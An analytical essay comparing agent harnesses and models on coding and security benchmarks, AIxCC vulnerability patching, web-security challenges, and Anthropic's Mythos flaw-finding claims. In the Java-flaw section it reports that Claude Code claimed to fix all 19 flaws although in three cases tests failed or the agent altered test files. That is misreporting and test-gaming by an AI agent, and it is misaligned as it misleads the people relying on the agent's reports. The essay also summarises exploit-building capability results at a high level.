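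Limits on time and money can have a similar effect. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. According to Scale Labs, its public part uses only code under licences that should discourage companies from training on it. When the benchmark came out, Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro* reported that GPT-5 scored 23.3% in SWE-agent. GPT-5 scored 36.3% in a later set of runs in the same harness, with no cap on cost and up to 250 turns. Those runs also used GPT-5's high reasoning setting, which may explain part of the rise. The score rose 13 points without a change of harness, more than most studies find when they change the harness.

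The SWE-bench Pro leaderboards can't show how much the harness matters because their operators deliberately hold it fixed. Scale AI used SWE-agent for its leaderboard runs, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses Terminus-2, which works only through the command line. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compares general harnesses directly, and the choice among them hardly mattered.

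The Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper reports a wider spread between harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) quotes its figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens. LangChain rose up the same leaderboard by changing only its harness, which suggests that there is considerable room to tune harnesses for this benchmark.

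Whether 5.7 points is a large difference depends on how much scores vary between identical runs. Ten repeat runs of one model in one harness on SWE-bench Verified can differ by as much as 6 points, according to work cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. In August 2025, lieret announced that switching at random between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 at every step scored 67.2%, while the models alone scored 65.0% and 64.8%. That 2.2-point gain over the better single model could easily be noise.

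*What Does a Harness Buy?* measured the noise by counting the tasks whose outcome changed between two runs. Rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is stronger evidence than METR's because it rules out an average gap of more than about a point. The gap is this small even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

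The same study found two large exceptions, both involving a harness called OpenCode. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. The likely cause is that OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a reply exceeded the maximum length, whereas Claude Code did. Replies exceeded the limit in 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of those attempts failed. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, although chance could still explain the gain. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

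The harness can have a bigger effect on cost. For a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Vats and Golev ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source general harnesses, with nearly the same instructions in each. Tokens per solved task is all the tokens an agent used, including on failures, divided by the number of tasks it solved.

| Harness | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
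|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

For each model, the success rates differ by 0 to 8 points. Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points, and only the 8-point gap comes close to being distinguishable from chance. Goose and OpenCode differ by a factor of about 40 in tokens per solved task.

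The 40-fold figure is probably too high. With Qwen, Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks and used 28,000 tokens per solved task, which is about 675,000 tokens in total, or 13,500 per attempted task. At an average of 18 turns per task, that is only about 750 tokens per turn, too few to include the history that the harness resends every turn. Goose reports a single total with no breakdown, and it may well leave out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a likely cause of the gap. The ratio between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which both report tokens in full, is 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax.

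Model providers discount text that they have recently processed, so a 40-fold difference in tokens does not mean a 40-fold difference in the bill, contrary to what Vats and Golev suggest. *What Does a Harness Buy?* priced each kind of token separately. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and 3 to 4 times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. The extra spending with GLM brought no detectable gain in success.

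The harnesses in Vats and Golev's study also failed in different ways, and the pattern was much the same for both models. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck. Only OpenHands-SDK submitted finished work that was wrong, and it also ran out of turns. OpenCode was more likely to run out of time. A user who can't check the work would be better off with the harness that stops when stuck, even if all three had the same score.

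### Which harnesses did each study compare?

If one general harness beats another by ten points with the same model, a company using the weaker one should switch. But the result doesn't show whether the company should hire specialists and build a pipeline for its field, because neither harness contained any such engineering. People still cite such gaps as proof that "the harness matters", and then use the phrase to defend specialised systems.

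Results from a harness tuned to a benchmark need the same care. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for specialisation in this area. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts in all. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a task-specific harness with a "generalist" harness that used the same tools and prompts across benchmarks. The task-specific harness won 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent has to reproduce the results of scientific papers.

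The first result is hard to attribute to chance. If the harnesses were equally good, 11 or more wins out of 12 would happen about 0.3% of the time. Nine or more would happen about 7% of the time, so the CORE-Bench result is weaker evidence. Both figures assume that the 12 comparisons are independent, which isn't quite true because some involve the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

It is less clear what the losing harness represents. Kapoor and colleagues built this generalist themselves, from a public toolkit, to work on science and customer service as well as code. The task-specific harness for SWE-bench was SWE-agent, a coding agent. So the comparison shows that in 2025 a coding agent was better at coding than an all-purpose agent, and a user today would choose a coding agent anyway. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the newest.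 The generalist was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons and may have done less work.

The same project also revealed a risk of specialised harnesses. Kapoor and colleagues ran a customer-service benchmark with a harness whose prompt contained worked examples. After paying for the runs, they found that some of the examples were questions from the benchmark itself, and they had to discard the results. If they had missed this, people reading the leaderboard would have attributed the harness's score to skill in customer service.

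The main studies set the following harnesses against each other.

| Study | Simpler or more general side | Other side | What a gap would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024 | A shell | Search and editing tools designed for bug repair | Specialist tools, for a 2024 model |
| lieret, 2025 | A shell | Anthropic's shell and editing tool | One extra tool and a different prompt |
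| METR, 2026 | ReAct or Triframe | Claude Code or Codex | The work that goes into a commercial product |
| *What Does a Harness Buy?*, 2026 | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code and OpenCode | Much the same, with a check for noise |
| Vats and Golev, 2026 | Goose | OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK | Design choices among general harnesses |
| Kapoor and colleagues, 2026 | An all-purpose agent | A harness made for the benchmark's task | Fit to the task, for models up to 2025 |

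Only the comparisons in the first and last rows can show a benefit from engineering for a particular kind of task, and both did. The studies with 2026 models all compare general harnesses with each other. They are good evidence that a user can pick almost any competent coding agent and get about the same success rate, but they don't show how a specialised pipeline with the same model would have done. Settling that would require testing a well-connected general harness against a pipeline full of expert knowledge, with the same model and budget, on tasks that neither builder had seen. Xu and colleagues' patching test, in which Claude Code outperformed the specialised designs, is closer to this than anything on SWE-bench.

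Software benchmarks also make Claude Code and Codex look more capable in general than they are, because repairing a Python bug is the job their makers designed them for. Even security research is a different problem, because SWE-bench gives the agent a written report of the bug, while security researchers have to find flaws that nobody has reported yet.

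## Do general coding agents match specialised security systems in controlled tests?

Computer security is a harder test for general harnesses than Python bug reports, because specialists have built elaborate systems for it and published their scores. In controlled tests, general coding agents have repaired known flaws about as well as agents designed for that job. On a set of web-security challenges, a plain agent scored 5 to 10 percentage points below two specialised systems that used similar models. None of these tests compared a plain agent with a complete cyber reasoning system on equal terms.

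### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the final using the organisers' data and help from all seven teams. The finalists' systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges made from widely used C and Java programs. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in the code, most of them new variations on old bugs, so that a model couldn't have memorised the fixes.

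A system scored points for an input that made a program crash, which proved that a flaw existed. It scored more for a patch that removed the flaw without changing the program's normal behaviour. Wrong submissions reduced its score.

The winning entry, Atlantis, took a great deal of engineering. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the report describing it, lists 46 authors from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. For development alone, the team had $100,000 of cloud computing and $150,000 of model credits. Atlantis had one bug-finding module for C, one for Java and one that handled both. These modules combined language models with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one crashes it, and with symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would reach a given line of code. For repairs, Atlantis had eight agents of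 different designs and a model the team had trained to look up relevant code.

Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest finalist teams, had AI write over 90% of its code and still finished fourth.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average of about $152 per task. Some papers still give the number of planted flaws as 70, which DARPA later corrected. Atlantis alone found 43 flaws and correctly patched 31.

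Zhang and colleagues found that reliability explained most of the differences in the final scores, so the scores are a poor measure of how good each design was. One challenge, based on the network analysis tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space for its compiled files and probably crashed the systems that came second and third. Another team found 41 flaws but received credit for only three patches, mainly because of a bug in how its system submitted them. In the laboratory, ordinary fuzzing with no language model found 34 of the 63 flaws. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied simple techniques would have ranked in the top three. Much of the teams' expertise therefore went into keeping a large system running for six days, which a test of patching alone doesn't measure.

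### Repairs with 2025 models

The best early evidence for specialised repair agents comes from the winning team's own tests. Kim and colleagues ran seven agents on 34 flaws from a practice round. The five they had built repaired between 27 and 34 flaws each. The other two, the open-source coding agents Aider and SWE-agent, repaired 18 and 17.

That gap overstates the benefit of specialisation. The team had kept refining its agents after the practice flaws were released, and Kim and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the agents' scores. Aider and SWE-agent also ran on cheaper models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, although one in-house agent also used o4-mini and repaired 33 flaws. In a later test on 22 flaws not used for tuning, Aider fixed one that the best in-house agent couldn't. Kim and colleagues suggest that complex tools can sometimes burden a model.

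After the final, Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They gave all 63 flaws to Claude Code and to MultiRetrieval, one of the eight repair agents in Atlantis, with both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. MultiRetrieval is a minimal security repair agent that searches the code by its grammatical structure and then writes a patch. Both agents received an input that triggered the crash, the error report and the stack trace. Each agent had three runs per flaw and could submit up to three patches per run. A flaw counted as repaired if any run produced a patch that passed the automatic checks and two experts then judged correct.

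Claude Code repaired 33 flaws and MultiRetrieval repaired 31. Of the 36 flaws repaired by at least one system, both repaired 28, Claude Code alone repaired five, and MultiRetrieval alone repaired three. That difference could be due to chance, so the two effectively tied. Claude Code cost about $120 to run in model fees, against $222 for MultiRetrieval.

MultiRetrieval, the specialised agent, produced patches that passed every automatic check for 57 flaws, a success rate of 90%, while Claude Code did so for 53. The experts then rejected 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 and 20 of Claude Code's 53, which left Claude Code ahead by 33 to 31. MultiRetrieval had repaired 33 of 34 flaws in the winning team's earlier test, but that test used only automatic checks.

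The seven finalists' complete systems together patched 16 flaws that neither of the two simple agents repaired, including some where the obvious fix was incomplete or the crash report was misleading. They also missed nine flaws that at least one of the agents repaired. Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses mostly to problems other than patching skill, such as never having found a crashing input. In one case, compiling Wireshark used up most of the 30 minutes that Atlantis allowed per flaw.

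Claude Code repaired 33 flaws and Atlantis 31, but the comparison is too uneven to favour either system. Claude Code received a crashing input for every flaw, while Atlantis had to find its own and did so for 43. Atlantis repaired 72% of the flaws it found, and Claude Code repaired 52% of those it was given. However, the flaws that Atlantis found may have been easier than the rest, and it could use newer models such as Claude Opus 4.

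The better complete systems submitted fewer wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues reported error rates of 16% for Atlantis and 21% for the runner-up, compared with 38% for Claude Code and 46% for MultiRetrieval. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the repaired program for a few minutes, or had a model criticise the patch. Kim and colleagues' figures are less favourable to Atlantis. Its patches for 42 flaws passed the team's own checks, but the organisers credited 31, so as many as 26% may have been wrong. Two other finalists had most of their patches rejected, largely because they submitted bursts of bad ones.

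### The same flaws with 2026 models

In early 2026, members of the winning team tested general coding agents on the same 63 flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten combinations of four general harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot) with five models. All were plain agents with no added instructions. Each combination had one run per flaw, with up to three attempts, and received the error messages after a failed attempt. The team reviewed all 630 results by hand.

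The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 flaws, or 71%, and the weakest repaired about 36. The weakest still did slightly better than Claude Code had with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The older score combined three runs and the new one came from a single run, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

The model mattered more than the harness. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 brought the clearest gain. With the model fixed, harnesses usually differed by only a few patches, and the harness from the model's own developer wasn't always the best. Copilot did better than Claude Code when both used Opus 4.6, and better than Codex CLI when both used GPT-5.3 Codex. This fits the software engineering results, where general harnesses also tended to score about the same.

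Forty-five repairs is more than the 43 that all seven finalists made together in 2025. But the plain agents had the crashing inputs and newer models, and Team Atlanta did not run a specialised agent with those models. MultiRetrieval with Opus 4.6 might have tied with the plain agents again or done better. The rerun shows that a plain agent in 2026 could do what took a specialised system in 2025, but it does not measure how much specialised engineering would still add.

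Among patches that passed every automatic check, about 20% were still wrong for the best combinations and 40% for the weakest. The team sorted 145 wrong patches, all of which had passed the crash test and the project's own tests, by type of fault. Some had more than one. Of the 145, 55 changed the program's normal behaviour, for example by adding a correct check followed by an early exit that skipped later work, and 38 hid the symptom, for example by enlarging an area of memory instead of correcting the miscalculation that made the data overflow it.

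The best plain agents in 2026 thus made wrong patches about as often as the most accurate finalists had in 2025, without the finalists' extra stages. One added stage still helped. Team Atlanta collected passing patches from several agents for the same flaw and asked a model to choose the best, without telling it which were correct. With three to ten candidates, the chosen patches were nearly always better overall than any single agent's, and at worst they tied. Three candidates worked about as well as more. This stage has no security knowledge built in, and its main added expense is running three agents instead of one.

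### Four designs on 19 Java flaws

Xu and colleagues tested more kinds of specialised design than the other studies did, using 19 of the Java flaws from AIxCC. Besides the fixed workflow and Claude Code, they ran a single agent with search, editing and testing tools made for patching, and a group of agents with separate roles, such as finding the cause, planning the repair and criticising failed attempts. The table shows how many flaws each design repaired.

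| Design | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 |
| Single specialised agent | 12 | 13 |
| Group of specialised agents | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 |

Claude Code's lead over the single specialised agent with Sonnet 4.5 comes from only a few flaws. Claude Code repaired five that the specialised agent missed, but missed two that the specialised agent repaired. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 45% of the time. The result is good evidence that Claude Code was not much worse, but weak evidence that it was better.

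Xu and colleagues had reason to hope for a different result, since several of them belonged to the Fuzzing Brain team, whose system was the basis for the fixed workflow. However, they wrote the single-agent and multi-agent versions for the study, so those versions had not gone through two years of competition engineering.

Claude Code used between 103,000 and 367,000 tokens on each flaw it repaired, while the fixed workflow with GPT-5 used between 3,000 and 30,000. Xu and colleagues describe general agents as more robust but, because of this token use, more expensive. The difference is less clear when the agents use the same model. On the 11 flaws that both Claude Code and the single specialised agent repaired with Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code's median was higher, at 178,000 tokens against 96,000. But the specialised agent used over half a million tokens on each of four flaws, and its total for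 the 11 was 6.3 million, against 2.0 million for Claude Code. Claude Code was also fairly quick, taking between 3 and 12 minutes on each flaw it repaired.

Claude Code reported that it had fixed all 19 flaws, but in three cases the patched program failed its tests or the agent had altered the test files. One of these three flaws was an infinite loop in the coordination software ZooKeeper. Claude Code stopped after an inadequate first change, while the group of specialised agents with GPT-5 fixed the flaw. Nobody reviewed the 16 patches counted as successful by hand, so some of them may also be wrong, as may some of the patches from the specialised designs.

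Xu and colleagues conclude that system design influences repairs more than the model alone does. This seems to contradict Team Atlanta because Team Atlanta compared mature general harnesses, which resemble one another, whereas Xu and colleagues compared very different designs. With Sonnet 4.5, the number of repairs ranged from eight to 16 across those designs. A specialised system can therefore perform much worse than an off-the-shelf coding agent.

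The four patching tests also differ in how they judged success.

| Test | Flaws | General coding agents | Specialised agents | How success was judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 34 | 17–18 | 27–34 | Automatic checks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 63 | 33 | 31 | Automatic checks and experts |
| Team Atlanta | 63 | 36–45 | None | Automatic checks and reviewers |
| Xu and colleagues | 19 | 16 | 8–13 | Automatic checks |

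The two tests that relied on automatic checks found the largest gaps, but one favoured general agents and the other favoured specialised systems. The only test that both included a specialised agent and had people review the patches found a tie. That test deserves the most weight, although its specialised agent was simple.

### A plain agent on web-security challenges

In all of these patching tests, the agents already had an input that triggered the flaw. A benchmark from the security company XBOW requires the agent to find the flaw itself. It has 104 small web applications, each with a deliberate flaw that exposes a hidden piece of text called a flag. An automatic check confirms whether the agent has obtained the flag, which is much harder to do by accident than passing a crash test.

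Developers of specialised security agents often report scores on this benchmark, but they tend to introduce a new design and a newer model together. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, tried to separate their effects. They first ran three general harnesses through the full set twice each, using GPT-5 with a limit of $0.75 per challenge. Each run had new random flags so that a model couldn't repeat one it had memorised.

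| Harness | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | $12.00 |

The choice of general harness did matter here. Codex solved 12 or 13 more challenges than the others in the first pass, a gap too large to attribute to chance. OpenCode and Pi gave up earlier on many challenges, which made them cheaper but left fewer opportunities to recover from a bad start. Codex may also have had an advantage because OpenAI makes both the harness and the model.

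Dhakal and colleagues then tried to improve Codex by adding a detailed description of the task and, separately, by adding security guidance to the system-wide instructions. Codex solved an average of 70 challenges with its default instructions, 61 with the detailed description and 64 with the system-wide guidance. Both modified versions also cost more. The version with system-wide guidance solved 60 challenges in one pass and 68 in the next, so part of the drop may be noise, and a better-written prompt might have helped more. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that a general agent needs to be told how a security expert works.

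### The architecture residual

Dhakal and colleagues define the **architecture residual** to estimate what specialised engineering adds. It is a specialised system's published score minus the average single-pass score of a plain agent using the closest available model.

MAPTA divides the work between a coordinator, agents that carry out the tests and an agent that validates the results. Using GPT-5, it solved 80 of the 104 challenges (76.9%). Codex, also using GPT-5, solved an average of 70 (67.3%).

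76.9 − 67.3 = 9.6 percentage points

PentestGPT V2 has 38 specialised tools, a memory, a method of estimating how hard different lines of attack will be, and a search procedure for choosing among them. Its published score with GPT-5.2 was 85.0%. Codex with the same model solved 84 challenges in one pass and 82 in the other, an average of 79.8%.

85.0 − 79.8 = 5.2 percentage points

Both specialised systems therefore scored higher than the plain agent. The size of the advantage depends on which plain agent is the baseline. If Dhakal and colleagues had used OpenCode instead of Codex, MAPTA's residual would have been nearly 24 points. They sensibly chose the strongest of three general harnesses, because a user could do the same. A weak baseline could make almost any specialised system look good.

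With a second attempt, Codex scored slightly higher than the specialised systems. Using GPT-5, it solved 81 challenges (77.9%) in at least one of two passes, one more than MAPTA. Using GPT-5.2, it solved 92 (88.5%), which is 3.5 percentage points above PentestGPT V2. The comparison favours Codex, because the specialised systems' published scores don't include a second attempt. Still, retries are an easy substitute for engineering when an automatic check identifies the successful attempt. They help much less with patching, because someone has to examine the patches that pass.

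Retries also cost money. MAPTA's run cost $21.38, or about 21 cents per challenge, against 27 cents for a single pass with Codex. Two Codex passes cost $55.42, about 2.6 times as much as MAPTA's run, and solved one more challenge. Most of the waste came from Codex's failures, which cost 51 cents on average, compared with 15 cents for its successes. Dhakal and colleagues credit MAPTA's planning with reducing such waste, although nobody has published MAPTA's costs for failures and successes separately. PentestGPT V2's reported median of 18 cents per challenge isn't comparable with the plain agent's average of 49 cents, because a few expensive failures can raise an average without affecting a median.

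### Is the specialised advantage shrinking?

The 9.6-point figure is for MAPTA and the 5.2-point figure is for PentestGPT V2, a different system by different people, so the drop doesn't show that better models are making specialised harnesses unnecessary. Finding a trend would require running the same specialised system with both models. Dhakal and colleagues didn't rerun either system. They took both scores from earlier papers, which used different budgets and very likely slightly different copies of the benchmark, since about 40 of the 104 applications needed repairs before they would run.

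Chance could also account for the fall. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 challenges in each of two passes, but the outcome differed between passes on 22 challenges. If an agent solves a challenge with probability *p*, two attempts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), twice the variance of one attempt. The estimated variance for a whole pass is therefore about 11, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.3 challenges. If MAPTA's score varies as much, the standard error of the gap between its single run and the average of the two Codex passes is √(11 + 5.5), or about 4 challenges.

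MAPTA's lead of 10 challenges is about two and a half times its standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. For GPT-5.2, where 18 outcomes changed, the same calculation gives a lead of about 5.4 challenges with a standard error of 3.7, which luck could explain. The two residuals differ by 4.4 points, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the drop is well within the range of chance even before accounting for the differences between the two systems.

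Newer models have improved the plain agent. With GPT-5.5, Codex solved 96 challenges (92.3%) in each pass and 99 in at least one. The 92.3% pass rate is slightly above the 91% that PentestGPT V2 reported with Claude Opus 4.5. Dhakal and colleagues raised the spending limit from $0.75 to $5 per challenge for GPT-5.5, but the extra money wasn't the main reason for the gain, since 89 challenges cost $0.75 or less. GPT-5.5 also used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.2.

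This comparison sets a newer model against an older system, and nobody ran a specialised harness with GPT-5.5. The benchmark could hardly have shown a benefit from one anyway. A plain agent that solves 96 of 104 challenges leaves only eight for a better harness to add, or 7.7 percentage points, which is less than MAPTA's lead with GPT-5. The most a harness can add shrinks as the plain agent approaches 100%, whether or not specialised engineering has become less useful. The benchmark is also public, and although its random flags stop a model from repeating a memorised answer, a model could still remember how a particular application works.

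Dhakal and colleagues take what they call a "middle position", that specialised harnesses can raise scores and reduce costs, but plain agents already solve most of the benchmark. They suggest that the specialised systems may gain from keeping track of long sequences of steps, abandoning hopeless approaches sooner, demanding proof of success and controlling a web browser, though they didn't test any of these separately. They mainly recommend that anyone presenting a new security harness also report how a plain coding agent does with the same model.

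That seems right for the evidence they had. On their scale, a residual of up to 5 points means two systems are practically equal, and one between 5 and 15 points means the design may help. PentestGPT V2 falls almost exactly on the boundary between the two, and MAPTA is in the middle of the 5-to-15 range. On this benchmark, the plain agent came close to the specialised systems with the same model but did not match them in a single attempt.

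The challenges are also tidier than real security work. Every application contains a weakness, whereas an agent searching ordinary software doesn't know whether there is one to find. The agent in a challenge also has a single target, faces no defender, and can use the flag to show whether its attempt worked.

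## How much of the real-world bug finding is owed to the model?

In early 2026 Anthropic used a general coding agent to search for flaws in ordinary software, which had no planted flaws or hidden flags. In April it announced that the agent, running a new model called Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. Security companies replied that far weaker models could find the same flaws with a good system around them. The evidence favours Anthropic on exploits, which are working attacks built from flaws, because changing only the model raised the number of successes at least tenfold. The model's contribution to finding flaws looks smaller, and a good harness can make up much of the difference between models.

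### What Anthropic ran

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, started Claude Code there, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to a request to find a security flaw. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test its guesses. It then either reported a flaw and demonstrated it, or said it had found nothing. In almost every successful run, nobody intervened after the prompt.

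Claude Code with such a short prompt is close to a plain agent, but Anthropic built a larger process around it:

- Each agent concentrated on a different file, so that agents working in parallel didn't keep reporting the same flaw.
- Claude first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw, and the agents started with the highest-rated ones.
- A crash detector called AddressSanitizer checked whether a suspected memory error was real.
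- A final agent read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.
- Professional security reviewers checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to developers.

Only the crash detector, the reviewers and the choice of targets drew on security expertise from outside the model. The model rated the files and judged the reports, and assigning one file to each agent would suit almost any search. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a tool can confirm them and partly because the team had long experience with them. The results are therefore weaker evidence about flaws that no automatic check can confirm.

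The searches also took many attempts. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD produced a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

The claim of thousands of serious flaws depends largely on the model's own severity ratings. Human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89%. Outsiders could check few of the flaws at the time, since developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic also sells access to its models, so it benefits when one of them looks exceptional.

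### The same harness with different models

A same-harness comparison changes only the model and keeps the harness and the number of attempts fixed, so a difference in score comes from the model. Anthropic could make this comparison because it had used the same simple harness in its earlier searches.

Anthropic also tested its models on two new academic benchmarks, described in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). In both, the agent starts with a known flaw and must produce a working exploit. ExploitBench runs every model in the same harness, while ExploitGym uses the harness each model's developer recommends, which is Claude Code for all Claude models.

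| Test | What counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | Working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | Working exploits of the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | Flaws exploited to run any code | 0 | 21 |
| Open-source projects, about 7,000 starting points | Basic crashes | About 250–275 | 595 |
| The same projects | Full control of the program | 0 | 10 |

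The Firefox result is the most striking, but the test measured exploitation, not discovery. Anthropic says in the system card, the safety report released with the model, that the agents started from crashes Opus 4.6 had already found. The formal version sorted the crashes into 50 groups and gave each model five trials per group, or 250 in all. Nearly all of the successful runs used the same two flaws. With those two removed, Mythos still did better than the older models. Across both versions, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, and not reliably. The target also lacked the sandbox and other defences of a complete browser.

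The crash test on open-source projects comes closer to measuring discovery, because the agents received code but no known flaw. Mythos caused a little over twice as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6, a much smaller gain than the tenfold increase on ExploitGym. This suggests that Mythos improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

These tests don't show what Opus 4.6 could have done in a better harness, but ExploitBench offers one clue. In its shared harness, Mythos exploited 21 of the 41 flaws to the point of running arbitrary code, and no other model got that far on any of them. One of those other models did so for two flaws in a proprietary harness. In these trials, then, changing the model raised the score much more than changing the harness did. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, but ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts.

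Carlini and colleagues say that these skills came from general improvements in Mythos's coding, reasoning and ability to work independently, and that Anthropic didn't train it specifically for them. If that's right, the gain did not come from security engineers moving their know-how from a harness into the training.

### AISLE's case for the system

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws, published a reply within two days of the announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company's founder, Fort, argued that "the moat is the system, not the model", where a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. Fort reasoned that security work consists of different tasks: scanning a large codebase, recognising a flaw, rejecting false reports, writing a repair, and perhaps building an exploit. A model that is excellent at one may be poor at another.

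On this view, finding bugs depends not only on a model's intelligence but also on its speed, the cost of running it, and the security expertise in the system that directs it. With a cheap model, users can examine every file instead of guessing where to look, as they would have to with an expensive one. Fort also pointed out that Anthropic's process of ranking files, testing guesses and filtering reports is itself a system, much like the one AISLE had used since mid-2025 with models from several developers.

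To support this, he took one of Anthropic's showcase examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and isolated the function that contained it. He gave the function to eight small or cheap models, with some background on where its data came from. Each answered in a single call, with no tools. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token.

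The models did much worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which only one of the eight explained in full. In the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with their owners' permission) points out that Fort's prompt also helped the models by telling them which behaviour of the code to consider. Fort acknowledged such hints and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

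A reader then gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and repeated it with six of the models, running each three times on both the flawed and corrected versions.

| Model | Flagged the faulty version | Correctly passed the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
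| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have matched the perfect score in the middle column. The models flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. An alarm therefore raised the odds of a real flaw by a factor of only 1.5 (100% ÷ 67%). If one function in a thousand had a flaw, and the models reacted to sound functions as they did to the repaired one, a full search would produce about 666 false alarms for each real flaw. The true false-alarm rate is probably lower, because the repaired function looks so much like the faulty one, but a human reviewer couldn't work with a rate anywhere near that high.

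Fort took the result as further support for his thesis, since a system has to catch a model's errors. That is reasonable, but the errors also weaken his original evidence. The eight-out-of-eight result shows that small models can explain this flaw once someone has chosen the right few lines of code, but not that they can distinguish those lines from sound code or find them in an operating system with tens of thousands of files.

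### A search with small models

Fort next built a scanner called nano-analyzer to test the missing step. *System Over Model* describes the scanner as a deliberately simple pipeline. One call to a cheap model writes a briefing on a file, another looks for flaws, and several more rounds try to reject each finding. The model can search the codebase for text, but it can't run code or decide which file to read next. The prompts contain worked examples and advice about common memory errors, so AISLE did supply security knowledge.

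This allowed a comparison of the same model with and without the pipeline on the FreeBSD flaw. In the earlier runs, GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly flagged the repaired function all three times. Inside the pipeline, where it could read the whole file, it correctly passed the repaired version in all three runs and caught the real flaw in two of three. The sample is very small, but the results support Fort's claim that a system can correct a weak model's tendency to raise false alarms.

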